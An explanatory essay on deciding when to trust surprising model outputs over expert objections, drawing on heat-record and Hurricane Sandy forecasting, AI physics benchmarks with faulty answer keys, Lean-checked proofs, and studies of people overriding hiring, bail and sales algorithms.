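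The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate differ greatly when events are rare. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, gives the results of Finley's American tornado forecasts from 1884. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was wrong 72 times, so the false alarm ratio was 72%. But those 72 errors were out of 2,752 cases without a tornado, so the false alarm rate was only 2.6%. Finley predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes that occurred, a hit rate of 55%, which makes the likelihood ratio about 21. Multiplying the prior odds of 51 to 2,752 by 21 gives about 28 to 72, which matches Finley's 28 correct warnings and 72 false alarms. Someone who put 72% into the formula as the false alarm rate would get a likelihood ratio below 1 and conclude that Finley's warnings made a tornado less likely.

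*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three AI models by counting hits and false alarms for records over land worldwide in 2022, excluding Antarctica. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Heat records in 2022 | Actual records missed | Predicted records that failed | False alarms per 100 actual records |
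|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | **47%** | 65% | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 70% | 50% | 30 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 82% | 50% | 18 |
| Aurora (AI) | 73% | **29%** | **11** |

HRES raised about as many false alarms as there were records. If records occur on 1 day in 1,000, its false alarm rate is therefore about 1 in 1,000, while Aurora's is about 1 in 9,000. A forecaster who doubted every heat record that HRES predicted would have been right about two times in three. But in this example, an HRES prediction would still raise the chance of a record from 0.1% to 35%, which is far too high to dismiss. An Aurora prediction would raise it to 71%. But Aurora missed so many records that its failure to predict one would, taken alone, lower the odds of a record by only about a quarter.

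These figures don't apply directly to Saturday's forecast of 46 °C. They combine forecasts from one to ten days ahead, and false alarms contributed more to HRES's errors at longer ranges, so a three-day forecast is probably more reliable than 35% suggests. The records are also for a calendar month, based on data from 1979 to 2017, and are less extreme than all-time records. A forecast just above a record counts as a false alarm if the temperature ends up just below it. Such a near miss is less likely when the forecast is five degrees above the record, but a software fault is a more likely explanation.

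Even deciding whether a heat record was set can be difficult. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports 795,818 heat records for 2022 in ECMWF's operational analysis and 622,799 in its reconstruction of past weather. Only 317,268 were in both, so a forecast could count as a hit against one dataset and a false alarm against the other.

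Biegert and colleagues' results also weaken the case for preferring physics-based guidance when a record is possible. HRES scored best when they looked only at days when records fell, but the AI models did better at longer ranges on a score that also counted false alarms. That score isn't neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) had tried to avoid the bias of looking only at record days by also selecting cases in which the forecast exceeded the record. HRES still did better, but they did not test Aurora. Biegert and colleagues found that the models differed mainly in how readily they predicted extremes. The models contained broadly similar information about extremes, although Pangu-Weather had less.

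### When another model agrees

Suppose the office's usual model puts the chance of a record at 58%, as in the invented example, and another model then also predicts a record. If the second model's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds of a record rise from 1.4 to 14, and the chance rises to 93%.

That calculation is valid only if the two models make their errors independently. Suppose the other model normally predicts a record on 60% of record days and 6% of other days, which gives the ratio of 10. If it shares the usual model's starting conditions, it might match 80% of that model's correct record predictions but also half of its false alarms. Its agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6, and the chance of a record rises from 58% to 69%. If it always repeated the usual model's prediction, its agreement would add nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that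 the AI models they tested tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data.

### Counting the rarity twice

The 58% already accounts for the fact that the town has never been hotter than 41 °C, because the calculation started from a 1 in 1,000 chance. Applying the same prior odds a second time would cut the chance from 58% to about 0.14%. Few people would do that calculation, but a forecaster who lowers the prediction from 46 °C to 43 °C only because 46 °C is unprecedented may be making a smaller version of the same mistake. Adjusting the prediction for smoke that the model leaves out is different, because the smoke is new information.

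Whether the forecaster still needs to account for rarity depends on the kind of output. A single physics-based run such as HRES shows one way the weather could develop. If it predicts a record, the forecaster still has to allow for how rare records are and how often such predictions fail, so it can be reasonable to expect something below 46.

Many AI weather models produce a single forecast, and developers often train them to minimise squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 40% chance of 46 °C and a 60% chance of 38 °C, the best forecast by that measure is 41.2 °C. That figure is already lower because the extreme heat is less likely, so a forecaster who lowers it again because such heat is rare is probably counting the rarity twice.

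A well-calibrated probability accounts for how rare the event is. Wessel and colleagues compared how often heat records occurred with the probabilities that several ensembles had given three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Actual records per 100 expected from the forecasts |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 (AI) | About 97 |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 94–96 |
| ECMWF, physics-based, uncorrected | 148 |
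| ECMWF, physics-based, with a statistical correction | 72 |

Lowering WeatherNext 2's probabilities substantially because records are rare would have made them less accurate on average. The uncorrected ECMWF ensemble predicted too few records, so the rarity of records was no reason to lower all its probabilities. With the statistical correction, the ensemble predicted too many, and a forecaster who knew this would have had good reason to lower them. These are averages for one year and can't show whether any particular 90% forecast was too high or too low, but they give a forecaster a better reason to adjust a probability than the fact that it looks extreme.

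### Acting on a forecast that is probably wrong

The forecaster's belief about Saturday does not settle what the town should do. Preparing for the heat costs the same whether or not it comes. Not preparing costs nothing if the day stays mild but a great deal if it does not. The *cost-loss rule* is therefore to act when

probability of the event > cost of precautions / loss they would prevent

The model behind this rule dates from 1952, and researchers still use it to judge forecasts, including in *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI ensemble. If opening cooling centres costs 2 units and would prevent a loss of 40 in record heat, the threshold is 2 / 40, or 5%, so even the 6.5% forecast justifies opening them. Doing nothing would lose 0.065 × 40, or 2.6 units on average, which is more than the 2 units spent on opening the centres.

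The rule also works over the long run. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on forecasting extreme rain a few hours ahead, adds up the cost of every precaution and the loss from every event for which nobody prepared. In the invented example, the model with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100 would lead the town to prepare on 10,690 days in a million, at a cost of 21,380. The 300 records it missed would cost another 12,000. The total of 33,380 is less than the 40,000 the town would lose by never preparing, even though more than nine in ten of the preparations would be unnecessary. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 2,000, the total would be about 14,400.

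Forecasters already issue warnings that will probably prove false. In the United States, 76% of tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, according to *False alarms and close calls*. Reducing that share is worthwhile, but an agency could do it by issuing fewer warnings and missing more tornadoes. Department of Commerce OIG's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025) found that the Weather Service met its false alarm target in 9 of 12 years but consistently fell short of its targets for detecting tornadoes and warning of them early enough.

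The strongest objection to acting on low probabilities is that false alarms may make people ignore later warnings. *False alarms and close calls* questions this common belief, but if the effect is real, the calculation should include it. Suppose the trust lost through each false alarm adds 1 unit of loss. At a probability of 6.5%, the average loss from opening the cooling centres rises to about 2.9 units, more than the 2.6 it would prevent. The town should then keep them closed, although at 58% it should still open them.

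People with different costs can reasonably act differently on the same forecast. The cost-loss rule shows how to use probabilities to make yes-or-no decisions, although *Predictability and economic value* (Richardson) describes a common perception that they are no use for this. A festival organiser who would pay 20 to prevent a loss of 100 should carry on at 6.5%, because that is below the 20% at which paying becomes worthwhile, while the town opens its cooling centres. If the forecaster published 46 °C as the expected temperature just to get the centres open, the organiser couldn't tell that the record was unlikely.

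## Testing a surprising output without asking whether it looks right

A rough probability may be enough for the town to decide about its cooling centres, but the forecaster can still improve that estimate by testing the forecast of 46 degrees before publishing it. A useful test tends to give different results for sound and unsound forecasts, and its result does not depend on how hot the forecaster thinks the town can get.

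### Tests for a single forecast

If a second model also predicts 46, the forecaster needs to know what the two models share. Magnusson, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Dependence on initial conditions versus model formulations for medium-range forecast error variations*, compared errors in the large-scale pressure pattern over a year of forecasts from the European model, the GFS, and a third model started from each centre's data in turn. Over Europe, two forecasts were most likely to go wrong on the same days if they shared starting conditions, but over the contiguous United States, sharing a model mattered more. An American forecaster therefore can't assume that different starting data make two runs of the same model independent.

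Models with different names can also share formulas. Magnusson, Ackerley and colleagues (2022), in *Skill of Medium-Range Forecast Models Using the Same Initial Conditions*, started seven centres' models from the same data. Models with similar formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes gave forecasts closer to one another than to those of the other models. Agreement is the strongest evidence for a forecast when the models share neither data nor formulas, because it then shows that the forecast does not come from a quirk in one set of data or formulas.

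Disagreement between models can mislead too, as it did when five models contradicted the European model's correct forecast that Hurricane Sandy would turn toward the coast. The ensembles contained more information than that five-to-one split. *Evaluation of forecasts for hurricane Sandy* (Magnusson, Thorpe and colleagues, 2013) reports that a week before landfall, about 40 of the 50 European ensemble members took the storm toward the coast, as did a few of the 20 American members. A National Weather Service forecaster noted at the time that some American members had resembled the European forecast for days. There were too few of them to confirm the turn, but they showed that a different model with different starting data could also produce it.

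The forecaster can also look at earlier runs. If the 46 first appeared this morning, it may be gone by this evening. Nine days before Sandy's landfall, the European model's main forecast showed the storm staying at sea. A day later, it showed the storm coming ashore in nearly the right place, and from seven days out it predicted landfall in every run. The American ensemble's probabilities jumped between runs, which made them hard to interpret.

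Successive runs share the model's simplifications, and they can also share errors in their starting conditions. A forecasting centre makes new starting conditions by correcting a short forecast from the previous cycle with the latest observations, so some errors pass from one run to the next. Agreement among ten successive runs is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent forecasts would be.

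Comparing the 46 °C forecast with the model's own climatology, as Emerton and colleagues did for Lytton, allows for the model's consistent errors. The town has never passed 41 °C in June. If the model always runs 3 °C too hot there, its forecasts for past Junes will reach 44 °C, and a forecast of 46 °C points to a real temperature of about 43 °C. If it always runs 3 °C too cool, its past forecasts will stop at 38 °C, and a forecast of 46 °C points to about 49 °C.

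The same comparison can show that a low probability deserves attention. Eight and a half days before Sandy's landfall, the European ensemble gave about a 20% chance of extreme winds above New York Harbour, where the normal chance is close to zero. But a forecast far outside the model's climatology may still be wrong, because a broken sensor or a new software fault could produce it as easily as a real heat wave. The centre also has to rebuild the climatology after a major upgrade, or the forecaster will be comparing the new model's forecasts with the old model's climatology.

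The forecaster can also check the output against physics. On a hot, sunny afternoon, air mixes through a deep layer, and dry air warms by about 9.8 °C for each kilometre it sinks. If the town is 100 metres above sea level and the model has air at 32 °C at 1,500 metres, mixing that air down gives 32 + 1.4 × 9.8, or about 46 °C. If the model has only 24 °C at that height, the same calculation gives about 38 °C. Air close to hot ground can be a degree or two warmer, but that would still leave six or seven degrees unexplained. The forecaster should then suspect a later step, such as the blend's correction for past errors.

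This calculation can't detect a model's error about the air aloft, because the model's ground temperature will be wrong in a way that is consistent with that error. It also shows only that 46 is possible, not that it is likely. And a limit is only as reliable as the calculation used to set it, and Phillips set his ceiling for Portland without one.

Finally, the forecaster can look up how the model did in similar situations. *Examination of GFS Medium-Range Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts in the North Atlantic* identified the 25 worst of 287 seven-day forecasts from 2012 to 2014. In 13 of them, the GFS had turned the storm away from the tropics too early or too sharply. That count is a weak reason to distrust a GFS forecast that turns a hurricane out to sea, because the 13 forecasts came from only four storms and five of them were for Sandy itself. When Sandy formed, a forecaster could have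 known about only one of the other three, Isaac. The count also covers only forecasts that turned out badly, so it leaves out the times when the GFS predicted such a turn and was right. To judge the model fairly, the forecaster should define "similar" before looking at the results.

### Removing the satellites from Sandy's forecast

Researchers can also rerun a forecast without some of its inputs to find out which ones it depended on. In *The Role of Satellite Data in the Forecasting of Hurricane Sandy*, McNally, Bonavita and Thépaut (2013) did this with the European model. Geostationary satellites stay above one point on the equator, at a height of 36,000 km. Polar-orbiting satellites, which circle much lower and pass near both poles, supplied about 90% of the observations the model used. In each test, the researchers withheld one set of data from 20 October, let the system run for five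 days without it, and then started a new forecast five days before landfall.

| Observations removed | Five-day forecast |
|---|---|
| None | Landfall in New Jersey at the right time |
| Geostationary satellites | Landfall in New Jersey, slightly mistimed |
| Any one of three groups of polar-satellite instruments | Landfall in New Jersey at the right time |
| All polar-orbiting satellites | **Sandy stays well offshore, then hits Maine a day or more later** |
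| All polar-orbiting satellites, with recalculated error estimates | Almost as good as with nothing removed |

For the first four days, the forecast without polar satellite data placed Sandy close to where the full forecast did. The important difference was over the North Pacific, where a low-pressure system started out very slightly too weak without the polar data. That error grew as it moved east, and by the fifth day it had changed the winds that should have steered Sandy ashore.

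The experiment shows that the predicted landfall depended on measurements of the atmosphere, not just on a tendency in the model to send hurricanes into New Jersey. However, a forecast that depended on a faulty instrument would also change if someone removed that instrument's data. An overseer can therefore use this test to find which inputs to check, but not to establish whether they are correct.

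Removing instruments one group at a time can also mislead, as the third row of the table shows. The landfall forecast stayed intact when any one group was removed because the groups could partly replace one another, and it failed only when all of them were missing. Someone who tested only single removals could have concluded that none of the groups mattered.

The last row shows how much the result can depend on how researchers run the test. The system weights new observations and its own short forecast by the estimated size of the errors in each. At first, McNally and colleagues kept the error estimates from the full system, so the model gave its short forecasts too much weight after losing most of its data. When they recalculated the estimates, the system gave the remaining observations more weight and rejected fewer of them. This corrected the five-day forecast but only marginally improved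 the one started a day later.

With the original estimates, that later forecast had also missed the New Jersey landfall. A forecaster who checked only whether successive forecasts agreed might have been reassured, because both made the same mistake. But when ECMWF ran an ensemble without the polar data, some members still predicted that Sandy would come ashore.

### Trusting the right model for the wrong reason

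Many meteorologists thought the European model had beaten the American one because it started with a more accurate picture of the atmosphere. *Superstorm Sandy and the importance of polar orbiting satellites in forecasting* (Masters, 2013) cited the satellite experiment and credited the European centre's better method of using polar data. Ryan Maue, a meteorologist at a private forecasting firm, objected, telling Climate Central that the American model had failed even with all the satellite data. The experiment could not have resolved his objection, because it compared the European model only with a version of itself that had less data.

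Bassill's *Accuracy of early GFS and ECMWF Sandy (2012) track forecasts* (2014) tested the explanation by starting every run from the American data and changing only the cloud formula. Runs with the American-style formula again took Sandy out to sea, while runs with the European-style one were about as accurate as ECMWF's forecasts, up to a week before landfall. Bassill concluded that the difference between the two centres' forecasts came almost entirely from this formula, not from starting data or resolution.

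The two experiments are compatible because the European model needed good observations to predict the turn, and the American observations were also good enough for a model with a suitable cloud formula. Starting data still mattered within the American system. *Diagnosis of the Source of GFS Medium-Range Track Errors in Hurricane Sandy* (Torn, Whitaker and colleagues, 2015) examined 80 forecasts from an experimental version of the GFS and found that Sandy's track depended partly on how much water vapour each forecast started with near the storm. Moisture affects how much cloud and rain form, so it may have changed the track through some of the same processes as the cloud formula.

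The usual explanation was also right on average. In the year-long comparison from 2015 and 2016, the third model forecast about as well as the European one five to seven days ahead when it started from European data, and worse when it started from American data. Meteorologists had assumed that what was generally true also explained Sandy.

Satterfield (2015), in *The Real Reason U.S. Weather Models Missed The Forecast on Hurricane Sandy*, recalls that most forecasters knew from experience that the European model was the better choice, but were wrong about why. Their choice rested on the model's record, so the mistake didn't affect it. The explanation would have misled them, though, if they had used it to predict something new. For example, they would have expected the GFS to predict Sandy's turn if it had been given European starting data, but Bassill's results suggest that, because of its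 cloud formula, it would still have predicted that the storm would head out to sea.

An overseer who trusts a model for a particular reason can check something else that would be true if that reason were correct. Bassill's experiment required a research project, but AI weather models are so fast that an office could run one twice before its deadline, starting from a different centre's data each time. If both runs gave 46, the forecaster would know that the number did not depend on one centre's starting conditions, though the AI model could still be at fault.

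### When the expert's answer is the mistake

By Saturday evening, a thermometer will show whether the forecast of 46 was right. In other fields, people often check a machine's answer against an expert's, and when the two differ, the expert may be wrong.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and each had an answer that was easy to check but hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them for under $3 each on average. Several more of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the researchers consulted the physicists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each case.

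Finding the wrong step in a calculation is better evidence of whose answer is right than the physicists' expertise or Astra's strong results on the other problems, because another physicist can check that step.

An overseer still should not assume that the expert is wrong. Without web search, Astra incorrectly rejected two of the problems as impossible. Rechecking only the disagreements also misses any error that the physicist and the model both made. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to help with their solutions, which could make shared errors more likely.

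Wrong answer keys are common in difficult tests. In a 2025 audit, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-written questions, were probably wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites that audit and reports a similar one for physics, covering four sets of questions. When the grader had rejected every attempt that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made at a question, physicists worked out what had gone wrong.

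| Question set | Faulty question or answer key | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | **143** | **95** | **12** |

The model was clearly at fault in only 12 of 250 cases, but it was not necessarily right in the other 238, because the first column includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys. In the second column, some answers failed because of how they were written. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The answer key had √6P/18 and the model gave P/(3√6), which is the same quantity. The automatic grader gave the model no credit because it compared the form of the two expressions, which in effect tested whether the answer looked right.

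The 86 faulty items from Humanity's Last Exam made up about 43% of a set of 202 physics questions. The true share could be higher, because the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. If the model made the same mistake as the answer key, its answer was marked correct and the question wasn't reviewed. Similarly, weather forecasters have no reason to check a wrong forecast that looks believable. For a fair estimate, an organisation should also audit a random sample of the cases where expert and machine agree.

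The auditors checked the question and the answer key before deciding whether the model was right. An overseer who disagrees with a machine can follow the same order. Another expert could also solve the problem without seeing either answer, so that neither the machine's reputation nor the first expert's influences the new answer.

### Accepting a proof that looks strange

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of an argument. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. It doesn't matter whether the argument is elegant or seems natural, or who produced it. Chandra and colleagues note that people with no formal mathematical expertise have solved some open problems by prompting AI agents. Readers don't need to consider these people's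 credentials if the proof has been checked.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be, shows that a proof can look right to one of the people best able to judge it and still not settle the question. Two mathematicians, Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, announced a proof in 2019. Aaronson, one of the people the conjecture is named after, described their paper in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. He had not yet studied it carefully, but he thought it looked "very approachable and clear" and noted that it involved all the concepts he knew a proof would need. The conjecture stayed open for another seven years.

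In November 2026, an AI system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Aaronson (November 2026) said that Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had also gone through it and understood it. Understanding the proof helps mathematicians use its ideas elsewhere, but they did not need to understand it to know it was valid.

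People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant. The conjecture is about polynomials, which are formulas that add and multiply their inputs. Take one with n inputs, each +1 or −1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. Let d be its degree, here the largest number of inputs that any term multiplies together, and let v be its variance, a measure of how much its value varies across all possible inputs. The *influence* of an input is the average squared change in the value when that input flips. The conjecture says that

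largest influence ≥ C × (v / d)^c

for some positive constants C and c that are the same for every such polynomial, however many inputs it has.

This matters for quantum computers because their probability of answering "yes" after T reads of the data is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If some piece of the data always has a large enough influence on that probability, an ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential unread piece until the rest hardly affect the answer. For most inputs, this takes more reads than the quantum computer needs, but not exponentially more.

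Now suppose that someone writing the theorem in Lean accidentally lets C depend on n, perhaps by introducing C after n instead of before it. The influences of all the inputs always add up to at least v, so the largest must be at least v / n, which is enough to prove the altered theorem. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but we would learn almost nothing from it about quantum computers, which matter most when n is enormous.

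A mathematician therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, including the order in which the constants appear. This still takes expertise, but the statement and definitions are usually far shorter than the proof. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so the mathematician can check that nobody has assumed the hard part without proving it. The mathematician can also test the definitions, for instance by having Lean prove that an input the polynomial never uses has zero influence.

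## When an expert's objection justifies an override

No program can check Saturday's forecast the way Lean checks a proof. After every available test, the forecaster may still think 46 °C is too high, and may be right, because no model uses everything people know about that day. The office needs a way to distinguish an objection that adds information from one that only restates the forecaster's disbelief.

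### Meehl's broken leg

In Paul Meehl's broken-leg example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that its data may not contain one.

Few real objections are this good. Anyone can confirm a broken leg with an X-ray, and it almost guarantees an evening at home. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions to a formula tend to make too many. An overseer can hold an objection to Meehl's standard by asking the expert three questions:

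1. What is the fact? A colleague should be able to check it.
2. How do you know the model lacks it?
3. Which way does it move the answer, and roughly how far?

Some of the objections from earlier cases do better on these questions than others.

| Objection | Can a colleague check it? | Does the model lack it? | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland's elevation, vegetation and latitude limit it to about 111 °F (2021) | Yes | No, weather models already represent these | About 9 °F lower |
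| Smoke kept Portland cooler than expected the summer before (2021) | Only for the previous summer, as nobody knew that smoke was coming | Possibly | Lower, by an unstated amount |
| Satellite and radar images show Melissa's eye forming (2025) | Yes | Probably, since the guidance started from older data | 5 knots stronger |

The second question is often the hardest, but sometimes an expert can answer it by checking when the model's data were collected. Cangialosi and colleagues describe the timing of a hurricane forecast. The forecast based on conditions at noon, Universal Time, comes out at 3 p.m., but the GFS run that starts from noon isn't ready until about 4 p.m. Forecasters therefore use the 6 a.m. run, which software shifts to match the storm's noon position and strength. If an aircraft finds a tight new eye at 1 p.m., the GFS guidance for the 3 p.m. forecast cannot reflect it, so the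 forecaster has reason to correct for it. By the evening forecast, the model may have used the aircraft's data, in which case a forecaster who makes the same correction again will count the eye twice.

Knowing a model's general weaknesses helps an expert look for missing facts. Cangialosi's *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* rates global physics-based models as good for forecasting a hurricane's track but not its intensity, and AI models as good for both but not for analysing the storm's environment. But these are general weaknesses rather than facts about today's storm, and the office should already have allowed for them when it set the default.

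The third question rules out objections that are true but don't support the change. For example, an unusual situation is a reason to publish a wider range, not a lower number. The direction of a change matters more than its size. If the model predicts a high of 46 °C for Saturday and the true high will be 43 °C, any figure between 40 and 46 is closer than the model's. A forecaster who lowers the prediction can overshoot by almost 3 °C and still improve it, while raising it at all makes it worse.

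### What forecasters add to the guidance

The US National Hurricane Center has good grounds for leaving the final decision to its specialists. Dan Brown's point about live aircraft and satellite data is an argument from broken-leg cues, since specialists see the storm's present structure before the models incorporate it. Brown also told AFP, in the story eNCA republished, that individual models can "wildly flip" their predictions from one cycle to the next, so specialists have to judge which models best capture a given storm.

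The scores give this argument some support. For Atlantic storms that were intensifying rapidly, or had been forecast to, official intensity forecasts from 2023 to 2025 had smaller errors than the models at nearly every lead time. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were among the best up to 36 hours ahead, but some blends and regional hurricane models did better beyond that, in a small sample. The Pacific result would make sense if the specialists' advantage came from seeing the storm's current structure, because that knowledge should matter most over the next day or so.

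Official track forecasts were also more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in effect. The centre credits the additional observations, such as those from aircraft. But Cangialosi and colleagues note that the same observations improve the models, so this result can't show how much the forecasters added.

Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) scored another national office's human forecasts against several kinds of guidance in an older study, *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. Their results show how much depends on which guidance the forecasts are compared with. Heavy rain here means at least an inch in 24 hours.

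| Human forecast compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| GFS and NAM, heavy rain one day ahead | Humans 20–40% better |
| European model, heavy rain one day ahead | Humans 5–15% better |
| Blend of many models, corrected for past errors, heavy rain | No significant difference in 2012 |
| Statistically corrected GFS temperatures, small human changes | Humans about 5% better |
| Statistically corrected GFS temperatures, changes of more than about 8 °F (4.4 °C) | Humans about 15% better |
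| European ensemble average, corrected for past errors, temperature 5–7 days ahead | **Humans worse** |

The forecasters had clearly improved on single models, helped by publishing their rain forecasts three to seven hours after the models' output arrived. But their advantage disappeared once software combined the models' forecasts and corrected their systematic errors, even though the combined rain forecast came out an hour before the human one. Much of the forecasters' improvement probably came from making the same corrections.

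The National Blend of Models is corrected in this way, so the forecaster looking at 46 °C should expect the comparisons less favorable to forecasters to apply. However, when forecasters changed a temperature by more than 8 °F, they usually moved it in the right direction, although the study scored those changes only against the corrected GFS and not against the best guidance. Software corrects recurring errors and has few examples to learn from in rare situations. Novak and colleagues also mention that forecasters can remove errors that the correction itself introduces. One such error is the blend's tendency to forecast temperatures that are too high for the first heat wave of the season. A forecaster who can show that this error has affected Saturday's forecast has a sound reason to lower it.

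### What happened when people overrode the model

Researchers have also studied overrides in workplaces where people get slower or poorer feedback than forecasters do, and most of the overriders did badly.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) examined 15 firms that recruited for the same type of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. After a site introduced the test, new recruits stayed about 25% longer. This mattered because the median stay was 99 days and recruits spent the first weeks in paid training.

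The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose ten greens (higher-rated) and ten yellows (lower-rated) apply for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. The manager chose each of those yellows over seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced the maximum of 50, so the exception rate is 28%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

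Among managers at the same site with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6% less time. To test whether individual exceptions were wise, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and 4% longer than the yellows, though the second estimate was imprecise. Managers did not seem to be giving up longer service for higher productivity, since their exceptions brought no measurable gain in output per hour.

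Hoffman and colleagues could not see job offers, so they could not tell a green applicant who turned the job down from one the manager ignored. The pattern held when they kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where refusals are a less likely explanation. They also caution that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs.

Judges who set bail have more training and a narrower task. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

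A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they estimated how the 80 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from the judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores.

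At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

Radiologists have a more obvious source of extra information in the patient's clinical history. In an experiment published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the history, which the AI had not used. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, the predictions made correct decisions more likely on average only when the radiologists also had the history. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent,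 although both came from the same X-ray. In a 2024 analysis of 140 radiologists, Yu, Moehring and colleagues found that years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit from AI help.

Sales planners do better than managers or judges when they override a prediction. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies where planners adjusted a computer's predictions of demand. The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help most, while smaller ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests wishful thinking about sales.

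### Why some overriders beat the model

In the bail study, which gives the most detailed answer, the judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, but the judges who beat the algorithm were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

To find how the better judges differed from the weaker ones, the researchers built a new algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the same facts the original algorithm had. The better judges made more accurate decisions than this imitation of them, so whatever else they were using helped. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation because whatever else they were using was mostly noise.

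In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money for release, while the weaker judges reported giving more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court data showed that the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. Forecasters who relied on the European model in January 2015 because of Sandy may have made a similar mistake.

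Meehl's standard separates the two groups fairly well. A defendant's addiction meets it because the addiction is a checkable fact that the score leaves out and could plausibly affect whether they will appear in court. A shocking case last week is also checkable, but it doesn't meet the standard because it involved someone else.

The results for large and small adjustments support the same conclusion. A planner who cuts a forecast by a third probably has a specific reason, such as a customer cancelling, while one who trims it by 2% may just be tinkering. Size is only a rough sign that someone has a reason, though, and if an office rewarded large adjustments, planners would soon make them without one.

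### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for instance about how well business students would do. People who had first seen how the model's forecasts turned out were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. They had seen the model make mistakes, which they forgave less easily than a person's.

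A forecaster who remembers the model's bad forecast last winter is at risk of the same error. Showing the forecaster's own misses beside the model's, for the same days, at least makes the comparison fair. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, and that a very small allowance worked about as well as a larger one. Small adjustments to sales forecasts often do harm, but if an office lets forecasters move a temperature by no more than 1 °C without explanation, it can lose at most 1 °C of accuracy on any day. That loss may be worth accepting if it keeps forecasters from discarding the model altogether. For larger changes, forecasters should have to name a fact that justifies the change.

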